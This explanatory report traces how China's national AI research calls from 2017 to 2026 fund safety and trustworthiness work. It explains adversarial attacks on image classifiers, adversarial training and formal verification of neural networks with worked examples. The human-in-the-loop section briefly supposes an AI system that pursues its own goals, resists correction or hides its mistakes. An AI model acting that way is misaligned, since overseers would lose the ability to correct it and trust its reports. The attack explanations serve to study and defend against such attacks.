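# Trustworthy and secure AI in China's national AI research programmes, 2017 to 2026

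## How China's central government turns a plan into funded research

China's central government funds part of the country's research on artificial intelligence (AI) by inviting teams to compete for projects. It publishes each invitation as a call (申报指南), a guideline with a numbered list of research tasks. For each task, the call sets out what the researchers must study and, usually, the targets (考核指标) they must meet by the end of the project. Some tasks concern the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI, such as how to keep an attacker from fooling a model, prove that a neural network's behaviour stays within specified limits, or train on private records without exposing them.

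Two lines of funding support these tasks. The first began with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. To carry it out, the Ministry of Science and Technology (科技部, or MOST) ran the "New Generation Artificial Intelligence" major project of Science and Technology Innovation 2030 (the AI major project), with calls in 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2022. Its successor, the National Science and Technology Major Project on New-Generation AI (the national AI programme), has issued calls through its own office since 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025). The second line is the National Key R&D Program, China's main central programme for applied research. It consists of special programmes (重点专项),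 each of which issues its own calls and covers one subject, such as cyberspace security.

### The 2014 reform

Most of the funding system behind both lines dates from December 2014, when the State Council (国务院, 2014) issued document 64, a plan to reorganise the central research programmes that award money by open competition. The reform did not change the steady funding that central institutes and universities receive without competing. The State Council complained of duplication, scattered resources, low efficiency and teams that applied for projects through several channels at once. These problems had grown over three decades as the government founded programmes without an overall design, including the 863 Program for high technology and the 973 Program for basic research, according to the policy commentary *《关于深化中央财政科技计划（专项、基金等）管理改革的方案》政策解读*.

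Document 64 sorted everything into five channels:

- the National Natural Science Foundation, for basic research;
- the national science and technology major projects (国家科技重大专项), for strategic products and industrial goals with a deadline;
- the National Key R&D Program, for research on public needs such as health and farming, and for technologies that matter to industry and national security;
- guidance funds, which use venture capital, risk compensation and similar tools to draw companies into innovation;
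- programmes for laboratories, research centres and talent.

The National Key R&D Program combined the 863 and 973 programmes, the national programme for key technology support, an international cooperation fund, and research money that the planning commission, the industry ministry and other departments had handed out separately. By the end of 2017 it had 50 special programmes, according to MOST's report on that year's work, *国家重点研发计划2017年度实施情况*.

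The reform also moved the management of individual projects from ministries to professional agencies (专业机构), mostly converted from existing research-management institutes. The agencies receive proposals, organise reviews, sign contracts and close projects, while a joint meeting of ministries, chaired by MOST, decides which programmes exist and what they cover. Beijing Review (2015) reported a hope that scientists, engineers and business experts would staff the agencies alongside administrators. MOST and the Ministry of Finance's *科技部 财政部关于印发《国家重点研发计划管理暂行办法》的通知* (2024) reflects a later reorganisation, which changed how the work is divided among MOST, other responsible bodies and the agencies.

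The AI major project does not fit neatly into the five channels. The national major projects are a small, high-ranking group, and the Party's central leadership and the State Council approve each one under a regulation issued by MOST, the planning commission and the finance ministry, *科技部 发展改革委 财政部关于印发《国家科技重大专项（民口）管理规定》的通知* (2017). In its notice for the 2021 AI call, MOST (科技部, 2021) listed the Innovation 2030 projects separately from the national major projects and the National Key R&D Program, while running the competition under document 64. The programme's office removed this ambiguity in 2026 by putting "national science and technology major project" in the title of its first open call that year, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*.

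### From the plan to the call

A national plan reaches research teams through several documents, the first of which is an implementation plan (实施方案). For the National Key R&D Program, the 2017 management rules from MOST and the Ministry of Finance (*国家重点研发计划管理暂行办法*) make this plan the basis for the split into tasks, the budget, the yearly calls, the choice of projects and the evaluation. The plan sets the problems to solve and the order in which to tackle them, normally over five years. The AI major project also had an implementation plan. MOST took the project's goals from it in the draft of the 2018 call (*科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*) and cited it again in the 2021 notice. Because implementation plans often stay unpublished, outsiders can tell from the calls which tasks MOST opened in a given year, but not which ones it postponed or dropped.

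MOST then drafts the yearly call with other ministries and the professional agency, and a committee of experts advises them. Under the 2017 management rules, each project must have specific, checkable targets, and the call may not dictate a technical route, openly or in disguise. MOST publishes the drafting experts' names with the call, and under the 2021 notice anyone who worked on the implementation plan or that year's call could not apply. The ban guards against people writing tasks for themselves, but in a young field it also means that the people best placed to define a task cannot carry it out if they help draft it.

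Next, MOST publishes a draft of the call. In document 25 of 2018, the State Council (国务院, 2018) told ministries to post calls online in advance, partly to catch duplicates and partly to give researchers more time. The terms of the competition can change between the draft and the final call. The draft of the 2020 call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, listed the task on AI safety as number 1.6, under basic theory. MOST's final text, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, listed it as number 2.1, under key technologies, where applicants had to raise two yuan elsewhere for every yuan of central money.

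Not every call is public. The 2017 rules allow closed calls for secret projects, and MOST marked the final AI call of 2022, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022), as visible only to registered users of the state's research management system.

### From the proposal to the final assessment

Under the 2021 notice, a team had at least 50 days from publication to submit a pre-proposal of about 3,000 Chinese characters that stated its goals and targets in full and its technical approach in brief. A recommending body, such as a ministry department or a provincial science office, had to vouch for the pre-proposal. The project leader needed a doctorate or a senior title and had to give the project at least six months of each year. Foreign scientists could lead a project if a mainland institution employed them.

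The agency first checked that applications met the clerical conditions in *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南形式审查条件要求*: complete forms, one recommending body, an eligible leader, and content that matched the task. Experts then reviewed the pre-proposals without hearing from the applicants, and the agency shortlisted three to four times as many as it meant to fund. Shortlisted teams had 30 days to file a full proposal, which the leader defended before a panel by video. If a task drew no more teams than it had places, MOST stopped the competition for that task and promised to reconsider it in a later call. A task in a published call was therefore not necessarily funded.

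Ministries have since shortened parts of the process. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (工业和信息化部, 2025) used a single round of applications for seven special programmes but kept the 50-day period.

The rules of the National Key R&D Program give the fullest account of what happens after projects are selected. MOST checks that the agency followed procedure and that the chosen projects match the call. The agency posts the list of winners for objections and signs a task contract (项目任务书) with each lead institution. From then on, the contract matters more than the call, because it sets the project's targets and how they will be checked, drawing on the proposal and the reviewers' opinions. A team that wants to change its main targets midway must apply, and MOST must review the change before the agency approves it. The 2017 rules list awards, acceptance results, funding and the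 choice of experts as matters for disclosure, but not contracts. Comparing a finished project with the public call may therefore not show whether it met its contracted targets.

Projects of three years or more undergo a mid-term check. MOST (科技部, 2018) issued the procedure, *国家重点研发计划项目中期检查工作规范（试行）*, in January 2018. A panel of five to seven technical, managerial and financial experts reviews the project's spending, its staffing and its progress against the contract's mid-term targets, and judges whether it can still finish as promised.

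When a project ends, the 2017 rules give the lead institution three months to prepare its papers and the agency another six to complete the assessment. A project passes if it fulfilled its contract on time. It fails if it missed its main goals for reasons within its control, or if it submitted false data. If events beyond anyone's control stopped it, the agency closes it without a pass or a fail. The rules allow peer review, outside testing and users' opinions as evidence, and the panel may also watch demonstrations. A finding that a project met its targets can therefore rest on an independent laboratory's measurements or on a good presentation. Document 25 later merged the technical and financial examinations into one final performance evaluation.

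### How to read a task

MOST's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), that year's AI call, shows the usual layout. Each task has a numbered title, followed by the research content (研究内容), which is a dense paragraph of problems to study, and then the targets. Some tasks end with application notes on who may lead or how many projects MOST will fund.

A task's targets are narrower than its research content. For example, the research content of Task 1.1 of 2021, on causal reasoning, ends with the aim of making models safer, more robust and easier to explain. Its targets cover explainability, an open-source software framework and trials in at least three large scenarios, but not safety or robustness. Targets also vary in precision. The same call set measurable targets for a chip, which had to draw no more than 300 watts and perform at least 400 trillion 32-bit operations a second, but it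 asked the causal reasoning team to release open-source work with "a certain influence" in downloads and registered use. In the first AI call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*, MOST left applicants to propose the targets themselves.

Unless a task had its own terms, the 2021 call allowed one or two projects per task, each lasting three to five years, with up to five sub-projects (课题) and ten participating organisations. A proposal had to cover all of a task's research content. For basic theory, MOST allowed up to four projects per task but only two organisations in each. These limits suggest that MOST expected pairs of laboratories to work on basic theory, and national consortia to take on other tasks, with companies building and testing the product.

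When a task calls for "one or two projects", MOST normally funds one. It may fund two if the best two proposals score about the same and follow clearly different technical routes. The money then comes in two phases, and after the first, the agency compares the results and decides how to support each project. Two awards under one task number therefore do not mean that both teams received full funding. This arrangement lets the government postpone a choice that reviewers cannot yet make from the proposals alone. For example, MOST could start both a project that tries to prove a network safe mathematically and one that attacks it until it breaks. MOST did not specify in the 2021 documents how long the first phase lasts or how close the two scores must be.

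Matching funds are the money that applicants must add to the central grant, and MOST sets them as a ratio to that grant. At 2:1, a team with a grant of 20 million yuan must find at least 40 million more, so central money covers at most a third of the project. Under the funding rules that accompany the 2017 management rules, matching funds can come from local governments, the applicants themselves or other outside sources. Whoever provides the money must commit to it in writing. Equipment and other assets cannot replace cash, and money from another central programme does not count. A project can fail its financial examination if the promise of funds was false. The two ministries' *财政部 科技部关于印发《国家重点研发计划资金管理办法》的通知* (2025), the current version of the funding rules, adds financial capital to the permitted sources.

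In the AI major project, the co-financing ratio for key technologies rose from 1:1 in 2018 to 2:1 in 2020. In 2021 MOST applied 2:1 to everything outside basic theory, except for two farming tasks at 4:1. In 2022 it exempted basic theory, most tasks on AI for science and a study of legislation for trustworthy AI. MOST seems to have asked for more co-financing where it saw a market. This is a problem for safety research, because companies are less willing to co-finance proof that a model resists attack, which is harder to sell than a better translation system. A high ratio also favours teams with a large industrial partner.

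### What *anquan* and "trustworthy" mean

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, which is protection against accidents, and security, which is protection against attackers. MOST's list of special programmes for 2017 includes food *anquan*, public *anquan* and cyberspace *anquan*, where the first means safety and the last means security. The same ambiguity arises in AI calls, where two 2020 tasks have the word in their titles. One, on AI safety theory and a verification platform, is largely about malicious inputs and defences against them, though it also covers systems whose failure could cause harm. The other is about a car whose driver shares control with a computer, where the danger is a crash. The intended sense is usually clear from a task's research content and targets, but rarely from its title.

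"Trustworthy" (可信) is even looser. In the calls it can mean robust, explainable, verifiable or accountable, and sometimes it is only part of a technical name. In the 2021 chip task it is part of "trusted execution", a hardware feature that shields running programs from interference. In a task on epidemic warning it describes health data that institutions share through a blockchain. Drafters could also use the word lightly. In the shared-driving task, they changed "robust and safe" in the draft title to "safe and trustworthy" and added "trustworthy" to the research content twice. In the targets, MOST changed only one term and added a demand for one or two proposals for international standards, but set no new measure of trust.

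### Adversarial examples, robustness and formal verification

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Changing a few pixels, too subtly for a person to notice, can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. An attacker with "white-box" access knows the model's inner workings and can calculate which changes will do the most damage. An attacker with "black-box" access sees only the outputs and has to probe the model by trying different inputs. A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such inputs and teach the model the right answers to them. It helps mainly against attacks similar to those used in training.

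Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs are noisy, unusual or manipulated. Researchers usually measure it by running a set of attacks or distortions and counting how often the model still answers correctly. The result depends on which attacks they chose, so a model that withstands ten known attacks may still fail against an eleventh.

Formal verification replaces the trial with a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a given range. For a classifier *f* and an input *x*, the property might be that *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every change δ no larger than a limit ε. If the proof succeeds, no attack within that limit can change the answer, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Researchers call a model with such a guarantee certifiably robust. The guarantee covers only the stated property, so a model that mislabels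 *x* can still pass if it gives every input within the limit the same wrong label. The computation required also grows steeply with the size of the network, so a target for formal verification means little unless it specifies how many parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, the method must handle.

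## 2016 to 2018: safety in the national AI plan and the first call for projects

When MOST opened the AI major project to applicants in 2018, none of the 16 tasks it listed was devoted to safety. It mentioned attacks on neural networks and the loss of control over AI systems only briefly, within a broader task on basic theory. The State Council had covered safety in far more detail in its 2017 plan, but it treated most of that work as a matter for lawmakers and regulators.

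### How AI joined the Innovation 2030 projects

On 28 July 2016 the State Council issued a five-year plan for science and technology innovation. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), a study of China's AI policy, lists the plan among the early national policies that made AI a key part of research strategy. According to Chang and Zhang (2020), in *AI scientific policies in China*, smart manufacturing was to be one of the Innovation 2030 projects, with a focus on AI technology. AI later got its own project.

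The computer scientist Pan Yunhe seems to have had a large part in that. According to an author's note at the bookseller Schweitzer Online, Pan led a strategic study called "AI 2.0", argued for AI's inclusion in Innovation 2030 and helped draft the 2017 plan. The note is publicity, but Pan's own writing supports the connection. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) lists big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media, human-machine hybrid intelligence and autonomous systems as its keywords. MOST later organised the AI major project around the same five directions. None of them is about safety, so anyone who wanted to fund safety research had to fit it under another heading.

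In June 2017 Wan Gang, the minister of science and technology, announced that a national AI plan was ready and that China would launch a series of core research projects (Ma and Zhang, 2017, *China intending to take lead with national AI plan*). The State Council published the plan on 20 July. A day later Wang Zhigang, MOST's Party secretary and vice minister, told Xinhua (新华社, 2017) that the new AI project would be added to Innovation 2030. The exact date of that decision is unclear, but the State Council wrote in the plan of cooperation with the "other" Innovation 2030 projects, so it apparently already counted AI among them.

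### Safety in the 2017 plan

The State Council began the 2017 plan with a survey of China's position that included a paragraph on risk. It described AI as a disruptive technology that could change employment, unsettle law and social ethics, violate privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It said China therefore had to take precautions early and "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" (*Full Translation*, translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017). The risks in this paragraph are effects on society and do not include models failing on unusual inputs or being manipulated by attackers.

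The translators used "safe" for *anquan* in that sentence and "security" in the heading of the plan's passage on supervision, so the two passages look less connected in English.

The plan's timetable also covers safety. By 2020 China was to have its first ethical norms and regulations for AI in some fields. By 2025 it was to have an initial system of AI law, ethics and policy, and the ability to assess and control AI safety (安全评估和管控能力). By 2030 the laws, norms and policies were to be more complete. The State Council set no measure for any of these goals, although it did set minimum sizes for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

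The plan lists privacy-preserving learning, which aims to train models without exposing individuals' records, as one of nine research topics under advanced machine learning. The State Council also wanted machine learning that people can explain and that copes well with new cases. None of the plan's eight key technologies is a safety technology, although the entry on collective intelligence mentions safe interaction.

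The most concrete safety item in the plan is a platform for basic data and safety testing (人工智能基础数据与安全检测平台), one of five support platforms. The State Council wanted it to provide public data, standard test sets, methods for evaluating the safety of algorithms, and testing tools.

Most of the plan's text on safety comes near the end, under "guarantee measures". On law and ethics, the State Council called for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy, property and the safe use of information. It wanted a system for tracing decisions and holding people to account, and it gave priority to safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, where products were closest to market. It also asked for a code of conduct for designers and ways to handle emergencies in complex AI settings. It went further by listing the "alienation" of robots (机器人异化) among the problems that China should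 study with other countries. The plan does not define the term, which in Chinese as in English can describe something people have made that then becomes foreign or hostile to them.

A separate passage covers safety supervision and evaluation. The State Council asked for:

- research on how AI affects national security and the protection of secrets, and a system to monitor risks and give early warning;
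- attention to employment in the near term and to social ethics in the long term;
- two layers of supervision, one holding designers accountable and the other overseeing how people use the product;
- tests and indicators for complexity, risk, uncertainty, explainability and economic effects;
- a testing platform that serves several fields, and safety certification for AI.

Some of these duties belong to regulators, but regulators cannot perform all of them without research. For example, an agency cannot certify that an image classifier is safe until someone has worked out which tests the classifier should pass and what passing them would prove. The plan does not specify who should do that work or how it should be funded.

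Wang made a similar distinction in the Xinhua interview. Asked how the government would respond to worries about jobs, ethics and safety, Wang named three measures: research on laws and policy, supervision and evaluation, and better training and social insurance. Wang mentioned the research project only in the next answer, on how MOST would carry out the plan.

### One core project and many supporting programmes

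The plan's design for research funding, known as "1+N", connects the two funding lines introduced earlier. The "1" is the AI major project. The State Council assigned it basic theory and key technologies of general use, and also asked it for continuing forecasts of AI's development and research on AI's social and economic effects and how to respond to them. Wang left out the forecasts and the social and economic research when describing the project to Xinhua.

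The "N" is AI research in all the other national programmes. The State Council gave each a part that suited its existing work:

- the national major projects on core electronics and chip-making equipment would support AI hardware and software;
- other Innovation 2030 projects, on brain science, quantum information, smart manufacturing and big data, would contribute breakthroughs from their own fields;
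- the National Key R&D Program would continue its special programme on high-performance computing and spend more on AI, with demonstrations in areas such as smart cities and farm machinery;
- the National Natural Science Foundation would back interdisciplinary work and free exploration.

Teams in these programmes were also to share their results on basic theory and general technology. Chang and Zhang write that the "N" was meant to advance theory, achieve technical breakthroughs and develop products together, with the core project as the link.

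The State Council did not assign safety research to either the "1" or the "N". A project on attacks against neural networks could belong to the "1" as basic theory, or to a special programme in the "N" as protection of computer systems. The passage does not mention the special programme on cyberspace security, which is the closest in subject. The State Council asked for clear boundaries between tasks but left MOST and the other ministries to draw them, so a reader who follows only the AI major project may miss safety research funded by another programme.

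### The 2018 call

MOST budgeted 870 million yuan of central money for the 2018 call and divided the 16 tasks into three directions: seven on basic theory, seven on key technologies, and two on new sensors and AI chips. It planned to fund up to three projects per task in basic theory and up to two per task in the other directions, or 39 projects at most. The average grant would have been about 22 million yuan with 39 projects, or about 54 million with one project per task. MOST did not publish the budget of each task, so the share that went to safety cannot be estimated.

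Both tasks with explicit safety content, 1.1 and 1.6, were in basic theory, the only direction for which MOST did not require matching funds. Teams could therefore study attacks or loss of control without first finding a company to share the cost.

MOST asked basic theory applicants to propose a "verifiable system" of international influence, with test data, a test environment and results, instead of setting fixed targets. "Verifiable" here means that others can check the system by experiment, not that it is formally verified.

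### Task 1.1: attacks on neural networks

In Task 1.1, "new-generation neural network models", MOST asked for new theories and methods on six subjects: the nonlinear mappings that networks compute, adversarial attack and security (神经网络对抗和安全性), networks that organise and evolve their own structure, specialised functions for neurons and modules, learning from few or no labels, and explainability. The stated goal, which did not include security, was to overcome limits such as the need for big data and to widen the range of real problems that networks can solve.

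The word for "adversarial" (对抗) can refer to attacks or to training methods in which two networks compete. In Task 1.4, MOST used it for a learning method to be combined with game theory. In Task 1.1, it appears next to "security", so it more likely refers to attacks.

A simple model shows why such attacks work. Suppose a classifier computes a score *w*·*x* + *b*, where *x* is the list of pixel values in an image, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant, and the label depends on whether the score is above zero. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε does the most damage by moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign to raise the score, or in the opposite direction to lower it. The score then changes by ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|), which grows with the number of pixel values *n*.

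A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 1/255, the smallest step in ordinary image files. The attack then shifts the score by about 5.9. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by only about 0.015, because most of the small changes cancel out. A tester using random noise could therefore find the model very stable and miss the weakness.

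Deep networks are not linear, but a white-box attacker can calculate a network's gradient, which shows how the model's error changes as each pixel changes. The attacker can usually change the model's answer by moving every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error and repeating this several times. The task's work on security is linked to its work on nonlinear mappings because the shape of the mapping determines how far a small change in the input can move the output.

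Adversarial training, the common defence, changes the quantity that developers minimise. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average error *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) over examples *x* with correct answers *y*. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst error that an attacker can cause within the limit:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

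Here |δ| is the largest change to any single pixel value. The developers must search for a damaging δ at every step of training, so training takes several times as much computation. They must also choose ε in advance, and the training does not cover changes larger than ε.

Explainability, the other safety-related subject in Task 1.1, concerns why a model gives a particular answer. One common method uses the same gradient as the attack, but to mark the pixels that most affect the score. If a model labels a picture "ship" and the marked pixels are all water, the developers know that it has learned to rely on the water instead of the ship. The method shows how the score responds to tiny changes around one image, so developers may learn little from it about how the model responds to larger changes or other images.

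A proposal had to cover all six subjects, but MOST did not specify how much of the work should concern attacks, which attacks a network should withstand, or how often it should withstand them. A team could devote one of its five sub-projects to security, or just a few pages of its final report.

### Task 1.6: keeping a person in the loop

In Task 1.6, MOST asked for hybrid intelligence, meaning systems that combine human judgement with machine computation. Researchers were to model the task, the environment and human behaviour under uncertain, fragile and open conditions. They were also to develop machine learning with a "human in the loop" and ways to evaluate the combined system. MOST wanted to avoid "decision risks and loss of control of systems" (决策风险和系统失控) that the limits of AI technology might cause.

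A person can enter the loop at different points. During training, people label examples or correct the model's answers. During use, the model can pass difficult cases to a person, or a person can watch it and step in.

Passing on difficult cases requires a rule. Let *p* be the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right, *C* the cost of a mistake, *h* the cost of asking a person, and *e* the chance that the person is wrong. Asking is worthwhile when

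(1 − *p*)*C* > *h* + *eC*

If a mistake costs 1,000 yuan, a person's time costs 20 yuan per case and the person errs in 3% of cases, asking the person costs an average of 50 yuan, including their mistakes. The case should therefore go to the person whenever the model's confidence is below 95%.

The rule works well only when the estimate *p* is accurate. Neural networks can report high confidence on inputs unlike anything in their training data. Suppose the model reports 99% confidence on a kind of image where it is right only 60% of the time. It will not refer these images to a human, so each decision will cost 400 yuan on average instead of 50. An attacker can cause the same failure deliberately, using an adversarial example that makes the model highly confident in a wrong answer. The security research in Task 1.1 is therefore still needed even with a human in the loop.

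People are also a weak point, because they may approve the machine's suggestions out of habit or have too little time to understand a problem before they must act. This is a good reason to model human behaviour, as MOST required. MOST also wanted human-machine cooperation to converge (可收敛), presumably meaning that it should settle on a solution.

"Loss of control" has a narrower meaning here than in much of the current debate on AI. MOST attributed the danger to the limitations of the technology, which make a system behave unpredictably when it meets a situation it cannot handle. The task does not mention a capable system that pursues its own goals or resists correction. A method for referring hard cases to a person helps with the danger MOST described, but does little against a system that hides its mistakes.

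### What changed between the draft and the final call

The phrase on adversarial attack and security in Task 1.1 was a late addition. It is absent from the 2018 draft, in which the task already included explainability. The phrase on loss of control in Task 1.6, on the other hand, is the same in both versions. Several other changes also touch on safety or on the reliability of AI:

| Task | Draft | Final call |
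|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Neural network models | Explainability, with nothing on attack or security | Adversarial attack and security added |
| 1.5 Collective intelligence | Predictable, guidable and sustainable | Predictable behaviour, guidable goals and a sustainable process |
| 2.2 Cross-media reasoning | Traceable and explainable, with accuracy above that of a mid-level expert | Traceable and explainable, with no accuracy threshold |
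| 2.4 Collective intelligence technology | Testing, verification and repair of software written by groups | Verification and explainability of group behaviour |
| 2.5 Human-machine cooperation | Smart manufacturing and self-driving named as uses | No specific use named |
| 3.3 Open-source AI platform and operating system | Included | Dropped |

MOST added security to one task and explainable group behaviour to another, but removed an accuracy threshold and the mention of self-driving, a field where the State Council had wanted early safety rules. It also added a statement of the whole project's goals, which include dealing properly with "new problems and new challenges" that AI may bring. MOST did not explain the changes in either version.

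MOST also raised the limit on projects per basic theory task, including Tasks 1.1 and 1.6, from two to three. It replaced the fixed three-year project period, 2018 to 2020, with one of three to five years.

### The plan's promises and the 2018 tasks

MOST took up explainability more widely than any other part of the plan's safety agenda, including it in Tasks 1.1, 2.2 and 2.4. Human oversight came next, in Task 1.6, which also matches an item in the plan's list of basic theory. In Task 1.2, on perception in open environments, MOST asked for systems that adapt when a change of scene would make their performance fall sharply, which is a form of robustness, though MOST did not use the word. The goal of Task 2.6, on unmanned vehicles and craft, includes safe interaction but sets no standard for it.

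MOST's phrase on adversarial attack went beyond the plan's research lists. The State Council had asked for algorithm tests and better cybersecurity for AI products, but had not named attacks on neural networks as a research topic.

Other promised work was missing from the 2018 call. MOST opened no tasks on privacy-preserving learning, the safety testing platform, AI law and ethics, safety certification or early warning of risks. It also opened none on AI's social and economic effects, although the State Council had assigned that work to this project.

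Despite these gaps, MOST may still have intended to keep the promises. The plan set 2025 as the date for being able to assess AI safety, and a ministry could reasonably start with theory and build a testing platform later. Other programmes in the "N" could also have covered some of the topics. But this order of work left teams that began in 2018 without a common safety test to meet, so even good results from two of them might not be comparable.

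*Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* makes the harsher judgement that research on fundamental challenges in AI and a debate on its ethics were both missing in China until the end of 2018. The claim about research is hard to reconcile with a call that devoted seven of its 16 tasks to basic theory. The criticism about ethics is stronger, because the State Council had written at length about the subject but MOST did not turn any of it into a task.

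### The winners, and the question of a 2019 call

No reliable list links funded projects to Tasks 1.1 and 1.6, so it is unclear which teams won them. Any firm commitment on security or human control would be in the winners' proposals and contracts.

It is also uncertain whether there was a call in 2019. None has come to light, but MOST could have kept one closed. A small clue is that a copy of the draft 2020 call at the Beijing Institute of Technology has a January 2020 date in its file address, so MOST had probably been preparing that call during 2019. MOST first gave safety its own task in the 2020 call.

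## 2020: a research task on AI safety theory and verification

In its 2020 call, MOST gave AI safety its own task, number 2.1, "AI safety theory and verification platform" (人工智能安全理论及验证平台). In 2018, attacks on neural networks had been one of six subjects in a task on network design. The 2020 task required a team to work on mathematical proof, software testing, training methods and hardware, and then build a platform for attacking and defending AI systems.

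MOST (科技部) set aside 560 million yuan of central government money for the call's 22 tasks but did not publish how much each would receive. An equal share would have been about 25 million yuan, and the 2:1 rule on matching funds would have required the winners to contribute about 50 million more.

### Measuring trustworthiness

The research content starts with "trustworthiness measurement" (可信度量) and formal verification for deep learning. MOST did not define the first term. In Chinese computer security, the phrase can also mean a check, made before a program runs, that nobody has altered it.

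For a classifier, one natural measure is the share of test inputs that it gets right whatever an attacker does within a set limit. Researchers can rarely compute that share exactly, but they can find upper and lower bounds. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. An attack then changes its answer on 300 of the 900, and a verifier proves that no attack within the limit can succeed on another 400. The remaining 200 are undecided, so the true share lies between 40% and 60%. A team that reports only the attack result will report 60%, which is the upper bound.

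Verification was meant to check the "consistency, reachability and safety" of a system's structure and behaviour. MOST did not define these terms either. In engineering, consistency usually means that a system matches its design. Reachability concerns which outputs or states the system can reach from given starting points, and safety means that none of these is forbidden.

### A proof that works and a proof that fails

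A network with two inputs is enough to show how verification works:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose the network's answer is right whenever *y* is above zero. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, *y* is 0.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 1, so the answer is right. The verifier has to establish whether the answer stays right when both inputs can vary.

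The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one step at a time:

| Quantity | Inputs vary by 0.1 | Inputs vary by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.1 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| y | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.1 to 2.2 |

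With changes of up to 0.1, *y* is at least 0.6, which proves the network robust at this input. With changes of up to 0.3, the lower bound on *y* is −0.1, so the proof fails.

Yet the network is still right everywhere in the larger range. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, *y* equals 2x₁ − 1, and if x₁ is smaller, *y* equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. Since both inputs are at least 0.7, *y* is at least 0.4 in either case. The interval method does not show this because it treats the two ReLU terms separately. The first term reaches its minimum only when x₂ is high and the second only when x₂ is low, so they cannot both reach their minimums at once.

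A verifier can complete the proof by splitting the problem into pieces, an approach called branch and bound. If it handles x₂ from 0.2 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.8 separately, the lower bounds are 0.1 and 0.2. Both are above zero, so the proof is complete. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with bounds much tighter than simple intervals.

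When a verifier cannot determine whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative, it may have to split the problem into two cases. With *n* such ReLUs, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion when *n* is 30.

A failed proof is therefore weak evidence against a model. Plain intervals can prove this small network robust only for changes below 0.25, although it is robust for any change below 0.5. An assessor who counts only successful proofs will underrate the model, and may be measuring the verifier's quality more than the network's.

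### Software with an AI component

MOST also wanted model-based development of software that contains AI. Here "model" means a precise description of the software, including its states and requirements, not a neural network. Engineers write this description first and check the finished program against it.

For example, a car that brakes for pedestrians might travel at 10 metres a second, take half a second to react and slow by 5 metres a second every second. It would cover 5 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking, so the camera's neural network would have to detect a pedestrian at least 15 metres away. The engineers would then have derived a requirement for the network from a requirement for the whole car.

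Researchers still cannot prove that a network detects pedestrians correctly, because nobody has a formula that separates pictures with a pedestrian from pictures without one. A verifier can prove the much narrower claim that small changes to a particular picture leave the network's answer unchanged. Proofs come closer to the real requirement when a network controls a machine with known physics. For example, CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, can verify that a network keeps a car at a safe distance over a period of time.

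The winning team also had to build a single tool for modelling, development and verification, and develop certification methods that use data from the running system. This data could help because a proof depends on assumptions that may stop being true when the system is in use. For example, a dirty camera lens can change an image by more than the proof covers.

### Three ways to test

MOST named three techniques from ordinary software testing for models too large or complicated to prove safe. It wanted these techniques for both white-box and black-box settings, and it also wanted automatic generation of test inputs.

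Differential testing compares systems that should agree. If one traffic-sign classifier labels a sign as a limit of 60 and another labels it as 80, at least one is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without knowing the right answer. The tester needs only black-box access to the systems. The method misses any mistake the systems share, which is a serious weakness if developers trained them on the same data.

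Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. The tester makes deliberately faulty copies of a program, called mutants, and counts how many the tests expose. In one mutant of the small network above, the second ReLU ignores x₂. At the original input this mutant gives *y* = 0.5, which is still above zero, so a test at that point alone does not expose it. At x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.8 the original network gives 0.5 but the mutant gives −0.3, so adding this input improves the tests by exposing the mutant.

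Dynamic symbolic execution can find such inputs. The tester runs the program on a real input, records which way the program goes at each branch, and uses a solver to look for an input that would send it the other way. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the small network's first ReLU is active because x₁ − x₂ is positive. A solver looking for an input within the 0.3 limit that makes this difference negative could return 0.7 and 0.8, which exposes the mutant. The tester needs white-box access and, in a large network, can reach only a tiny part of the possible branch combinations.

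### Training a model so that a proof succeeds

Developers can also train models in ways that make them easier to verify. MOST asked for certifiably robust learning that scales to large models, and for research on how new forms of adversarial training relate to verification.

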